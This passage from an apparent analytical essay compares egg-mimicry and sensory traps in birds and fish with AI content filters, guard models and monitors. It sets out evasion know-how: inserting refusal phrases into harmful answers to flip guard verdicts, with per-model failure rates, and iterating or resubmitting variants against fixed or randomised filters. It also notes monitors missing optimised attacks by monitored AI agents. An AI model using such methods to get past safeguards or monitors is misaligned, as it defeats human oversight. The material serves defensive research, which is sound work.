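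Hardt and colleagues proved that a raised threshold of this kind is close to the best possible rule whenever the cost of a change depends only on the difference in cost between the new state and the old one. They apply the same reasoning to spam, arguing that a filter should rely on features that are hard for the sender to give up, such as a link to malicious software, without which the message is worth much less to its sender. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and errors in the estimated costs.

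With more complicated costs, the best rule is much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it well is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to locally best rules, which no small change would improve. Under a similar assumption, no efficient method finds these in general either. Both results concern the worst case, so a developer may still find a useful rule for a particular filter.

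Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret may not avoid the problem, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

### How filters differ from hosts

Developers of content filters can learn different things from the egg study and the two games, because a filter's situation differs from a prinia's in several ways.

Filters get little help from chase-away evolution, because harmless users do not change their writing to stay distinct from attackers. A prinia with unusual eggs raises more young, so the population's eggs become less like the parasite's, but a chemistry student gains nothing by writing less like someone who wants to make a weapon, and usually does not know how such a person writes. If a filter blocks the student's question, the student may reword it, but only until the filter accepts it, and an attacker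 can copy the new wording as easily as the old. Nearly all the adaptation on the defending side therefore has to come from the developer.

A deployed filter also stays the same until its developer updates it, so a filter that misses an attack will normally miss an identical one the next day. An individual prinia, by contrast, can learn what its own eggs look like, and a bird that eats a harmless fly adjusts its expectations at once. But updating a filter can be much faster than evolution. Once a developer has an example of a successful attack and a filter that detects it, the new filter can replace every copy of the old one within days, while a new egg colour takes many generations to spread.

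Attackers can test many variants, and this may be the most important difference. A female cuckoo finch cannot redesign her eggs after a host rejects one. A person whose request is blocked has lost a few seconds and learned something about the filter. Suppose that each variant has a 1% chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* variants succeeds is

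1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 63% for 100 variants and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent. Variants that share a weakness tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each failure, as Alfano and colleagues' search program did, does better than chance.

Attackers also don't have the cuckoo finch's genetic constraint. They can combine features from any number of earlier attempts, including other people's. An olive-green egg is safe from mimicry because no single line of parasites has both pigments, but an equivalent combination of features in content would probably not stay safe for long.

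A test with a fixed set of attacks measures how a filter performs before attackers adapt to it. Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary filter, for example, missed 94 messages in one test and 481 in the next. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated many that had passed fixed tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that a monitor for AI agents missed 0.2 to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when researchers optimised the attacks.

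Defences can still slow an attacker's search. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, expert testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. That delay may be enough to stop an attacker with little time or skill, even though the filter can still be beaten in principle.

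The sender can also be an AI system that a monitor is watching. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch such systems are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

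## Removing reliance on a spurious cue

A cue that misleads a receiver in one situation is often useful to it in another. A fish that ignored everything yellow and wriggling would no longer mistake a male's tail for food, but it would also miss its prey. A good repair therefore has to stop the mistake but keep the useful response, and animals have evolved at least two ways to do this.

### Fish that stopped biting

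Splitfins (Goodeinae) are small freshwater fish from central Mexico. Males of several species have a yellow band along the edge of the tail, and when the tail moves, the band looks like a wriggling damselfly larva. Splitfins eat these larvae, so the band is a sensory trap. It draws a female towards the male, and she may try to eat the band.

Biologists tested six species, which range from having no band to having a vivid one. Females of all six spent more time near males with conspicuous bands, even if males of their own species had none. The feeding response varied much more between species. Fish from species with a faint band or none bit at banded tails, and one species attacked a banded tail before a real larva. Fish from species with elaborate bands rarely bit them, although the bands still attracted the females.

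Saldívar Lemus (2010), in *Coevolución antagonista*, measured how the confusion affects females' feeding and weight. Pregnant females of the same six species spent a week in tanks with live larvae to eat, next to a tank holding two males with vivid bands. Females of *Xenotoca eiseni*, whose own males have no band, did worst. They spent 19.7% of the observed time watching or following the males and less than 1% looking for food, and lost an average of 9.8% of their weight. When the neighbouring males were nearly bandless, they spent 2.4% of the time watching or following them and about 11% looking for food, and lost about 5% of their weight.

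The females ate about as many larvae in both cases, so the extra weight loss may have come from chasing the males or from missing smaller food. The bandless males also belonged to a different species, so the band may not fully explain the difference. *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap* (Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus, 2012) also reports that females forage less efficiently when their food shares visual features with the band, and that this affects some species more than others.

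If this loss of food drove the evolution of resistance, females from species with elaborate bands should now lose the least weight. Four of the six species fell in exactly the predicted order, but four species would do so by chance one time in 24. One exception, *Characodon audax*, has no band but lost almost no weight, apparently because it notices the slightest movement of a larva. The other, *Ameca splendens*, has the most elaborate band but lost 9.3%. It eats mostly plants, and the tanks had none. With live pondweed in the tank it lost 6.0%, though this improvement was not statistically significant. The experiments are good evidence that the band can reduce how much a female eats, but weaker evidence that this caused the resistance.

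A resistant female might need a stronger stimulus before she bites at anything yellow, or she might have learned to tell a band from a larva. A higher threshold for biting would make her miss larvae too. Among the four species that fit the prediction, those with more elaborate bands ate more larvae, which suggests that their females can tell the difference. But females of one of these species ignored their own males' bands and still bit at the more conspicuous bands of other species, as if their threshold had risen just enough to exclude their own males' bands.

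### Lampreys that kept the old response

Sea lampreys are eel-like fish that migrate into streams to breed. Their larvae live in stream beds, and migrating adults follow the larvae's odour, which marks a stream where young can survive. This odour contains a compound called 3kPZS. Mature males release the same compound from their gills, and it attracts females that are ready to spawn. These females die within about a week, so following larvae instead of males would waste much of their remaining time.

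Buchinger, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *A pheromone antagonist liberates female sea lamprey from a sensory trap*, found out how spawning females avoid this mistake. Larvae release more of a second compound, PZS, than of 3kPZS, while males release more 3kPZS. A mixture with at least as much PZS as 3kPZS doesn't attract spawning females, because the PZS cancels the attraction of the 3kPZS.

Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, tested whether females make the same distinction earlier, while they are still migrating. They released tagged females in a Michigan river where an island splits the stream, and pumped a different odour into each channel. Mixtures with the larval ratio of 3kPZS to PZS (1 to 10) and the male ratio (100 to 1) each attracted the females. When both were present, the females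 showed no significant preference, but only 31 entered a channel, so the test could have missed a modest one. Migrating females did prefer the complete odour of larvae to that of males, probably because larval odour contains other attractive compounds.

Lampreys therefore evolved reliable communication between the sexes without losing the original response to 3kPZS. Fissette and colleagues suggest that a migrating female loses little by following a male's odour, since the odour probably also leads to a suitable stream. A female splitfin that chases a tail instead of a larva loses food, so there was stronger selection to change her feeding response.

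### How guard models learn to trust refusals

Some guard models judge both whether a chatbot's answer is harmful and whether the chatbot refused the request. A refusal phrase is good evidence that the chatbot refused, but it does not settle whether the answer is harmful, because the same answer can also contain harmful instructions. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces how guard models come to rely on refusals for both judgements.

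The problem starts with how developers collect training data. They often get harmful answers from chatbots without safety training and harmless answers from chatbots with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts. So an answer hardly ever contains both a refusal and harmful content. Feng and colleagues counted how often each combination occurs among the answers to harmful prompts in two widely used datasets.

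| Type of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that looked only for refusals would correctly label 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of those in GR-Train. Every refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled harmless, so a classifier couldn't learn from that dataset that an answer can contain a refusal and still be harmful.

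To find out whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted short refusal phrases into answers that humans had labeled harmful, leaving the rest unchanged. They used three phrases and three control sentences that contained no refusal. For each set of three, the failure rate is the percentage of all harmful answers for which at least one insertion changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The table gives the results for insertions at the start of 282 answers.

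| Guard model | Training data | Harmful answers caught, unaltered | Changed by a control sentence | Changed by a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 0.7% | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| LlamaGuard3, 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 4.6% | 18.1% |
| LlamaGuard3, 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
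| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 3.6% | 4.9% |

WildGuard missed about a third of the harmful answers even without an added refusal phrase. Adding the phrases changed its verdict on more than half of those it had caught, so it caught about 30% of all the harmful answers regardless of which phrase was added. On a second set of 394 harmful answers, its failure rate was 54.8% with phrases at the start and 59.4% with phrases at the end.

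The smaller guard in each family generally did worse than the larger one, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points across both test sets and three positions in the answer. The smaller LlamaGuard3 was especially sensitive to phrases at the end of an answer, where its failure rate on the second test set was 39.1%.

The two Nemotron guards barely distinguished refusal phrases from control sentences. Their training data, Aegis2, include 5,200 artificial safe answers that go beyond plain refusals, for example by offering an alternative, explaining the danger or changing the subject. A guard trained on such answers has to learn signs of a harmless answer other than refusal. This probably helps explain the result, but the guards also differ in design and underlying model. A firmer test would be to train one version of the same guard on plain refusals and another on these fuller answers.

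WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal and not just to particular words. Part of a refusal phrase changed fewer verdicts than the whole phrase, and a fragment that expressed no refusal changed none. But in the five guards that report verdicts on both harm and refusal, a phrase that changed the harm verdict also changed the refusal verdict in only 19 to 66% of cases. Feng and colleagues therefore had reason to think they could weaken the cue's effect on judgements of harm without losing the guard's judgement of refusal, much as splitfins stopped biting at the band without losing interest in the male.

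### Suppressing the shortcut inside a guard

The guards are neural networks built from many small components, including attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at each position. Feng and colleagues looked for the few components that make a guard rely on refusals as a cue.

They first collected about 300 training examples in which a guard flagged a harmful answer on its own but not after a refusal phrase. They added 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals, to preserve what the guard already did well. Then they froze the guard's weights and gave every attention head and neuron a switch that assigned it to one of two sets.

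Training adjusted only the switches. With just the first set active, the guard had to reproduce its original verdicts on the ordinary examples. With just the second set active, it had to reproduce the mistaken verdicts. The training minimised

*L* = 10 · *L*(correct verdicts, first set) + *L*(mistaken verdicts, second set) + 10 · (size of second set)

where the first two terms measure how badly each set reproduces its assigned verdicts. The last term keeps the second set small, so that it captures the shortcut and little else. (The procedure differed slightly for the GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.) At the end, the researchers permanently disabled the second set by setting the relevant weights to zero. The repaired guard needs no extra computation, and finding the components took a few hours on one graphics processor.

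Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because they had little to repair. The second set contained 0.7 to 8.6% of the components. The average failure rate for phrases at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The repair also worked on two other test sets and for phrases in the middle and at the end, positions it had not used. The five guards that report refusals still recognised nearly all genuine ones, with the average share falling only from 98.9% to 96.9%.

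Part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging answers. The seven guards caught 76.7% of unaltered harmful answers after the repair, compared with 71.6% before, but their average F1 fell slightly, so they must also have flagged more harmless answers. For the smaller LlamaGuard3, the reported scores imply that false alarms roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 12%. For WildGuard, false alarms rose only from about 2.1% to 3.3% while the failure rate fell 35 points, so its repair looks much more like a real loss of the shortcut.

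The result also depends on which components are disabled. Disabling only attention heads left WildGuard with a failure rate of 16.0%. Disabling only neurons reduced the rate to zero, but WildGuard then caught just 30% of unaltered harmful answers. A low failure rate alone doesn't show that a guard works well, because a guard that misses most harmful answers has few correct verdicts left to change.

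The repair was least effective for the two GuardReasoner models, whose failure rates were still 11.7% and 8.5% afterward. The tests after the repair used the same three phrases as the repair. Before the repair, trying six phrases instead of three had raised the smaller GuardReasoner model's failure rate from 21.7% to 28.1%. A sender who tried new wordings might therefore get past the repaired guards more often than these results suggest.

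### Changing the training

Other common options for a developer who can retrain a filter include rebalancing the data, training for the group on which the filter performs worst, and adversarial training. The first two require sorting the training examples into groups by both label and cue.

In the earlier log-odds example, where the cue matched the label 99% of the time and the content 90%, the groups and the errors of two simple rules are:

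| Group | Share of data | Errors, using only the cue | Errors, using only the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, without the "safe" cue | 49.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmful, with the "safe" cue | 0.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Harmless, with the "safe" cue | 49.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmless, without the "safe" cue | 0.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Average over the data | | 1% | 10% |
| Average with equal groups | | 50% | 10% |
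| Worst group | | 100% | 10% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the data, so it favours the cue. Rebalancing gives the four groups equal weight, either by counting each rare example 99 times as much as a common one or by discarding most of the common examples. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so the filter learns to rely on the content. Discarding would shrink a dataset of 10,000 items to only 200.

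Worst-group training instead minimises the highest error rate of any group. In practice, it keeps shifting weight to whichever group the filter currently gets wrong most often. This helps when some groups are harder than others, since equal weights might not be enough for the hardest one. But if a group is hard because many of its labels are wrong, the method gives those mistakes more weight. In this example, either method lowers accuracy on data like the original training set from 99% to 90%.

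Neither method alone could repair WildGuardMix, because it contains no harmful refusals. There are no examples to give more weight to and no error rate to reduce. GR-Train has 114 harmful refusals, so each would have to count about 172 times as much as a harmless one. A large network could memorise those 114 examples, in which case it would make no errors on them in training but might still fail on new ones.

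For a known cue, the obvious solution is to create the missing training examples by adding refusal phrases to harmful answers and labelling the results as harmful. Feng and colleagues did not include a guard retrained on such examples, so their results do not show whether suppressing components works better than improving the data.

Adversarial training does not require anyone to name the cue. For each training example, a search looks for a changed version that the filter gets wrong, and the filter then trains on that version with the correct label. In symbols, it minimises the average of

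max *L*(*x*′), over all *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

where *x* is the original example, *A*(*x*) is the set of changes the search may make and *L* is the filter's error. If a refusal phrase is among the permitted changes and works well, the search will tend to find it without the developer having thought of it.

The developer still has to define *A*(*x*), which is harder for text than for images. A tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture's meaning intact, but changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a person or another model has to check that the label still applies. The search also takes a lot of compute. Evaluating ten versions of each example adds roughly ten evaluations to every training step.

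Training on attacks can also cause more false alarms, as it did with Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5, or weaken detection of other attacks, as it did with the MTK detector. Full adversarial training searches for attacks again as the filter changes. This might limit both problems, but it can only correct weaknesses that the search finds.

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Where it fails |
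|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced data | The cue, and which examples have it | Discarded or heavily repeated examples | A group is empty or very small |
| Worst-group training | The cue, and which examples have it | Lower accuracy on typical data | A group is empty, memorised or badly labelled |
| Adversarial training | Which changes preserve the label | Many extra evaluations | The search misses an attack |
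| Suppressing components | The cue, and examples where it causes errors | Possible damage to other abilities | Useful features share the same components |

The methods that need groups become harder to use as the number of cues grows. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures in which a car's type usually matched both the background and a nearby object. City cars mostly appeared in streets beside objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in fields beside animals such as cows. Each cue matched the car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both were wrong in only 25 of every 10,000 pictures (0.05 × 0.05). With a third cue of the same strength, all three would be wrong in about one picture in 10,000.

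Some methods don't need labels for the cue because they guess which examples contradict it. One approach trains a first model and gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. But wrong labels and unusual content also cause errors, and if the cue is never wrong, no examples contradict it. Li and colleagues point out that no method can remove shortcuts without assuming something about which features are spurious. If two features always agree in the data, we can't tell from the labels alone which one matters.

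### When one cue replaces another

Removing one spurious cue can make a filter rely more on another. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning shows why. Suppose that two spurious cues and the content all predict the label perfectly, with saliences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they always occur together, learning stops when their strengths are also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first cue is absent from the start, the second cue and the content have to account for the whole outcome, so their strengths double to 0.6 and 0.4.

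Real image classifiers can behave this way. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard training set, carry a Chinese watermark, and that classifiers had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures cut the accuracy of one widely used network from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark somewhat affected even models trained on far larger collections of internet images.

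They then examined a network trained on pictures repainted in random styles, which was meant to stop it relying on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, so it seems to have relied more on the watermark for that class. But the watermark reduced its accuracy across all classes by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, so whether the repair increased reliance on the watermark depends on the measure. A more general method, which trains on pictures with patches pasted in from other pictures, did better than the ordinary network on both measures. Reducing reliance on one shortcut therefore risks increasing reliance on another, but not every repair does so.

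*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how several shortcuts interact in language models as a question for future research. Fomin's probes show signs of the same difficulty, as other features seemed to make up for the deleted shortcuts. So do Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations of animal signals, in which new biases kept arising.

Suppressing components may be less likely than retraining to replace one spurious cue with another, because the remaining weights stay the same and the guard learns nothing new. But disabling part of a network changes the relative influence of the remaining parts, so a cue that had little effect before could have more afterwards. Feng and colleagues tested their repaired guards for the refusal shortcut and for general accuracy, but not for other spurious cues.

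A developer can check whether a model has replaced one cue with another by testing the cues separately and together. In the car pictures, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when only the background was misleading, when only the nearby object was, and when both were. Accuracy in the last and hardest case could improve even while the model relied more on one of the two cues. They also proposed a training method that deals with several cues at once, but it needs a list of the kinds of cue to remove. The abstract of *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* describes the same limit in earlier work, which assumed that developers already knew the possible shortcuts or could find them with tools that show what a model attends to.

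## Variable signatures and signals that are costly to fake

Correcting a receiver one cue at a time leaves the original as easy to copy as before. Some birds have evolved a defence that changes the original instead. Each female lays eggs with her own combination of colour and pattern, so a parasite egg that matches one clutch will usually look wrong in a neighbouring nest. Biologists call a feature that varies between individuals in this way a signature.

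### Why egg signatures work

Suppose that a host population has *n* equally common signatures and that each female accepts only eggs with her own. A parasite that lays in a random nest then finds a match one time in *n*. More generally, the chance of a match is

Σ *h*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the share of hosts with signature *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of parasite eggs that copy it. If every *h*ᵢ is 1/*n*, the total is 1/*n* whatever mixture of eggs the parasites lay. But if 70% of hosts share one signature, parasites that copy it match 70% of nests. Hosts with rarer signatures then raise more young, and the common one loses ground.

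A few traits can produce many signatures. Three background colours and four patterns give 12 signatures if they combine freely, but only four if each pattern always comes with the same colour. In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015) found that host species had less predictable combinations of traits than species without parasites, but not significantly more variation in each individual trait.

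A signature also has to be consistent, because a female whose own eggs vary can't reject a slightly odd egg without risking one of hers. Suppose that eggs differ along a single scale. Eggs within a clutch have a standard deviation of *w* around the clutch's average, and clutch averages have a standard deviation of *b* across the population. Suppose also that the parasite's eggs have exactly the same distribution as the host's. If a female tolerates losing 5% of her own eggs by mistake, she can reject anything more than 1.96*w* from her clutch's average. She then accepts a random parasite egg with probability

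P(|*z*| < 1.96*w* / √(2*b*² + *w*²))

where *z* follows the N(0,1) curve. This is 74% if *b* equals *w*, 22% if *b* is five times *w* and 11% if it is ten times *w*. Only the ratio matters, so halving the variation within clutches helps as much as doubling the variation between them.

### Three hosts compared

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, studied three warbler species that live side by side in southern Zambia. Cuckoo finches there parasitise tawny-flanked prinias most often, but they also try to parasitise at least 8% of red-faced cisticola nests. Nobody has recorded a cuckoo finch egg in a rattling cisticola nest at the site, although rattling cisticolas are hosts elsewhere in Africa.

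Spottiswoode and Stevens took ten measurements of each egg, five of colour and brightness as a bird would see them and five of pattern, and combined them into a single distance between any two eggs. A species' variability is the average distance between its eggs from different clutches. To measure discrimination, they replaced one egg in each nest with an egg from another female of the same species. The discrimination figure in the table is the distance from the host's own eggs within which a quarter of the rejected eggs fell, so a higher figure means cruder discrimination.

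| Host | Variability | Discrimination | Foreign eggs rejected | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.651 | 0.467 | 63 of 125 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.461 | 0.374 | 23 of 37 | Not simulated |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.381 | 0.283 | 33 of 59 | 52% |

Hosts with more variable eggs discriminated less finely. Spottiswoode and Stevens produced the last column by randomly pairing host eggs with real cuckoo finch eggs on a computer and predicting the outcome from the birds' behaviour in the experiments. Variable eggs and fine discrimination protected hosts about equally well. Red-faced cisticolas needed finer discrimination for the same protection because their parasites' eggs were closer copies, with an average distance of 0.471, compared with 0.625 for prinias.

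These predictions are rough because the researchers had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from red-faced cisticola nests, and their measurements explained only about a quarter of the variation in either host's behaviour. The discrimination figures may also partly reflect the eggs used in the tests, since eggs from different females differ more in a species whose eggs vary a lot. Spottiswoode and Stevens tried to limit this problem by giving all three hosts difficult choices.

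Both defences have drawbacks. A host that rejects odd eggs may throw out one of its own, and an unusual colour may make an egg easier for predators to see or quicker to overheat. The eggs of village weavers introduced to places without their usual cuckoo have since become less variable, as expected if variability is a disadvantage when there is no parasite.

A host with one good defence may also gain little from a second. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) looked for this pattern in 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Among species with parasites, those whose eggs had less predictable combinations of traits had less consistent clutches. Species without parasites showed no such relationship, but the difference between the two groups was no longer significant when the researchers left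 out two unusual species.

### A near-perfect mimic that usually fails

The African cuckoo copies the eggs of the fork-tailed drongo so well that researchers occasionally overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) trained a statistical classifier on the colour and pattern of both species' eggs. It correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

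Drongos are much better at detecting foreign eggs. When Lund and colleagues swapped one egg in each of 114 nests for another drongo's egg, the hosts rejected 76 of them. The overall difference in pattern explained these decisions better than any single feature did, so different features probably revealed the foreign egg in different nests. The researchers then simulated 1,000 cuckoo eggs in random drongo nests and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of them. When they assumed that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%.

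The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs and the model of rejection explained about 30% of the variation. But the large gap between the two predictions is good evidence that signatures provide most of the protection. A drongo can detect cuckoo eggs that have almost no consistent difference from drongo eggs because she compares them with the rest of her clutch. The earlier limit on detectors still applies to anyone who can see only the one egg.

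### How the variety persists

*How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* (Liang, Yang and Takasu, 2017) models another host and its cuckoo. Eggs in the model are white or blue, with or without spots, which gives four types. In the main example, hosts accept 80% of parasite eggs of their own type, 10% of those that differ in only colour or only spots, and 1% of those that differ in both. If all four types are equally common, hosts accept about 25% of parasite eggs on average, close to the one in four from the simple calculation.

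In this example, the four types remain equally common only if each trait's mutation rate is above about 0.2% per generation. At lower rates, the types keep rising and falling. Parasites that copy the most common host eggs spread, those hosts decline, and another type becomes the most common until parasites that copy it spread in turn. Liang and colleagues consider a mutation rate of around 0.01% more likely, which would make these cycles continue indefinitely. The cycles are shorter where parasitism is more common, and four times as much parasitism halves their length.

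Researchers have found only spotted eggs in the real cuckoo population, although some hosts lay plain ones. According to the model, either cuckoos with plain eggs will appear and spread, or hosts with spotted eggs will die out. The model assumes that daughters inherit egg type only from their mothers. This may be wrong for the host, since the related tawny-flanked prinia seems to inherit egg colour from both parents.

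### Different filters in different places

Harmless users have no reason to give their messages signatures. An operator could compare a message with earlier ones from the same account, as a drongo compares eggs, but a new account has no earlier messages. Operators could more easily vary the filter. The three Zambian warblers relied on partly different cues, so one host might reject an egg that another would accept. Similarly, if each service used a different filter, an input that passed one might be blocked by another.

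How much this helps depends on whether the filters make the same mistakes. If two filters miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful inputs, the fraction that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose that each misses 10%. If ρ is 0, an input that passes the first has a 10% chance of passing the second. If ρ is 0.5, the chance is 55%.

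The usual objection to relying on variety is that filters trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. General-purpose language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best filter from each of several suppliers may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

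The 60% figure depends on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline, such as one that accounts for some questions being hard for every model. Differences between models are also not always useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of how differently models produce their outputs predicted shared failures only modestly, partly because the models differed so little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of software in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

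Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small chatbot, including a guard model, two probes and a filter for improbable text. An automated search then tried to get 100 kinds of harmful answer past each safeguard in turn. The guard model stopped nearly everything. Among the other six, success against one safeguard correlated with success against another at 0.49 to 0.65.

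Most of this overlap between safeguards came from some harmful answers being easier to obtain than others, rather than from a shared weakness. Two runs of the same search against the chatbot with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected chatbot gave each kind of answer removed 71% of the average association between safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts from these searches. Four safeguards blocked between 0 and 30 prompts each, while the guard model blocked 786. A prompt that passed one of the four usually passed the other three, mainly because they blocked so few. The guard model was less dependable than this test suggests, since a second kind of search succeeded against it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first.

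These results weaken the objection but don't refute it, because the safeguards, apart from the two probes, shared no training data. Filters that share training data can learn the same shortcut, as both sizes of GuardReasoner did with refusals. Giving filters different information may help more than changing the supplier. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes, which read a model's activations, seem to pick up signals that complement those a separate text classifier uses.

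### Randomised and changing filters

An operator can also vary the filter from one request to the next. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and the use of spam and intrusion detectors and found this made them harder to evade. A related design keeps several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that two research groups independently broke an early version of this design, and describes when such ensembles can still help.

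Randomness also helps a sender who resubmits an input unchanged. If the input has a 1% chance of passing on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success, the same as the 100 variants in the earlier example. A filter with no randomness would give the same verdict every time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared random and fixed versions of three defences for image classifiers. In two of them, the fixed version was about as robust as the random one under the usual settings. The third defence adds noise to an image and then removes it. Its random version classified 88% of attacked images correctly, compared with 67% for a version with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using three worked as well as full randomness.

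An operator could avoid the problem of repeated attempts by permanently assigning each account a randomly chosen classifier. This is closer to an egg signature, since verdicts would vary between accounts but stay consistent within each one. A sender could still open more accounts, so the benefit would depend on how hard that is.

Evidence for secret or frequently changed classifiers is more indirect. Secrecy keeps a sender from studying the filter in advance, but Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can learn enough about a simple filter from its decisions to evade it. Frequent changes shorten the time each evasion works. However, the UK AI Security Institute's expert testers needed only several hours to find a general way past a recent model's safeguards, so a filter changed monthly would be exposed for most of the month. In the spam game, as the filter changed, the spammer kept returning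 to words that had worked before. A new version trained on the same data may also keep the old shortcut.

### Signals that are costly to fake

A sender can copy a signature only by luck. A signal can also be kept reliable by ensuring that the wrong sender would lose more than it gained by producing it, however well it knew what to copy.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as the peacock's train are reliable because they are a handicap. Only a male in good condition can bear the burden, so the train shows that he is in good condition. This idea, the handicap principle, became the standard textbook explanation after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

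Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that Grafen's model actually shows that honesty depends on how the trade-off between gain and loss differs between senders, and that an honest sender need not lose anything by signalling. Suppose attracting a mate is worth 10 to any male, and a bright display takes away 4 from a strong male and 15 from a weak one. Only the strong male gains by displaying, so the display is honest. It would still be honest if the strong male lost nothing by displaying, because a weak male would still lose 5 overall. But if the display took 4 from both, both would display, and females couldn't use it to tell them apart.

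A difference in gains can have the same effect. If displaying sets every male back 4 units, but attracting a mate is worth 10 to a strong male and 3 to a weak one, only the strong male gains by displaying. By contrast, a sensory trap such as the splitfin's yellow tail band can attract a female simply because it looks like food.

The dispute is partly about words. Some biologists already define costly signalling by the potential cost of faking, so a signal can cost an honest sender nothing. Számadó and colleagues want to drop the label because it encourages researchers to measure the costs to honest signallers. The dispute is also about evidence. The handicap principle predicts that honest signals are more wasteful than they need to be, but Számadó and colleagues say that studies of peacocks' trains, bowerbirds' bowers, deer antlers and chicks' begging calls have failed to support this. They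 have long criticised the principle, which other biologists still use.

On either reading, a filter needs signals that are harder for an attacker to produce than for a student. Polite wording is equally easy for both, so it is poor evidence of good intentions. Charging everyone for each request may be worse than useless. If an answer is worth 1 to the student and 5 to the attacker, a charge of 2 drives away only the student.

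### Signed provenance

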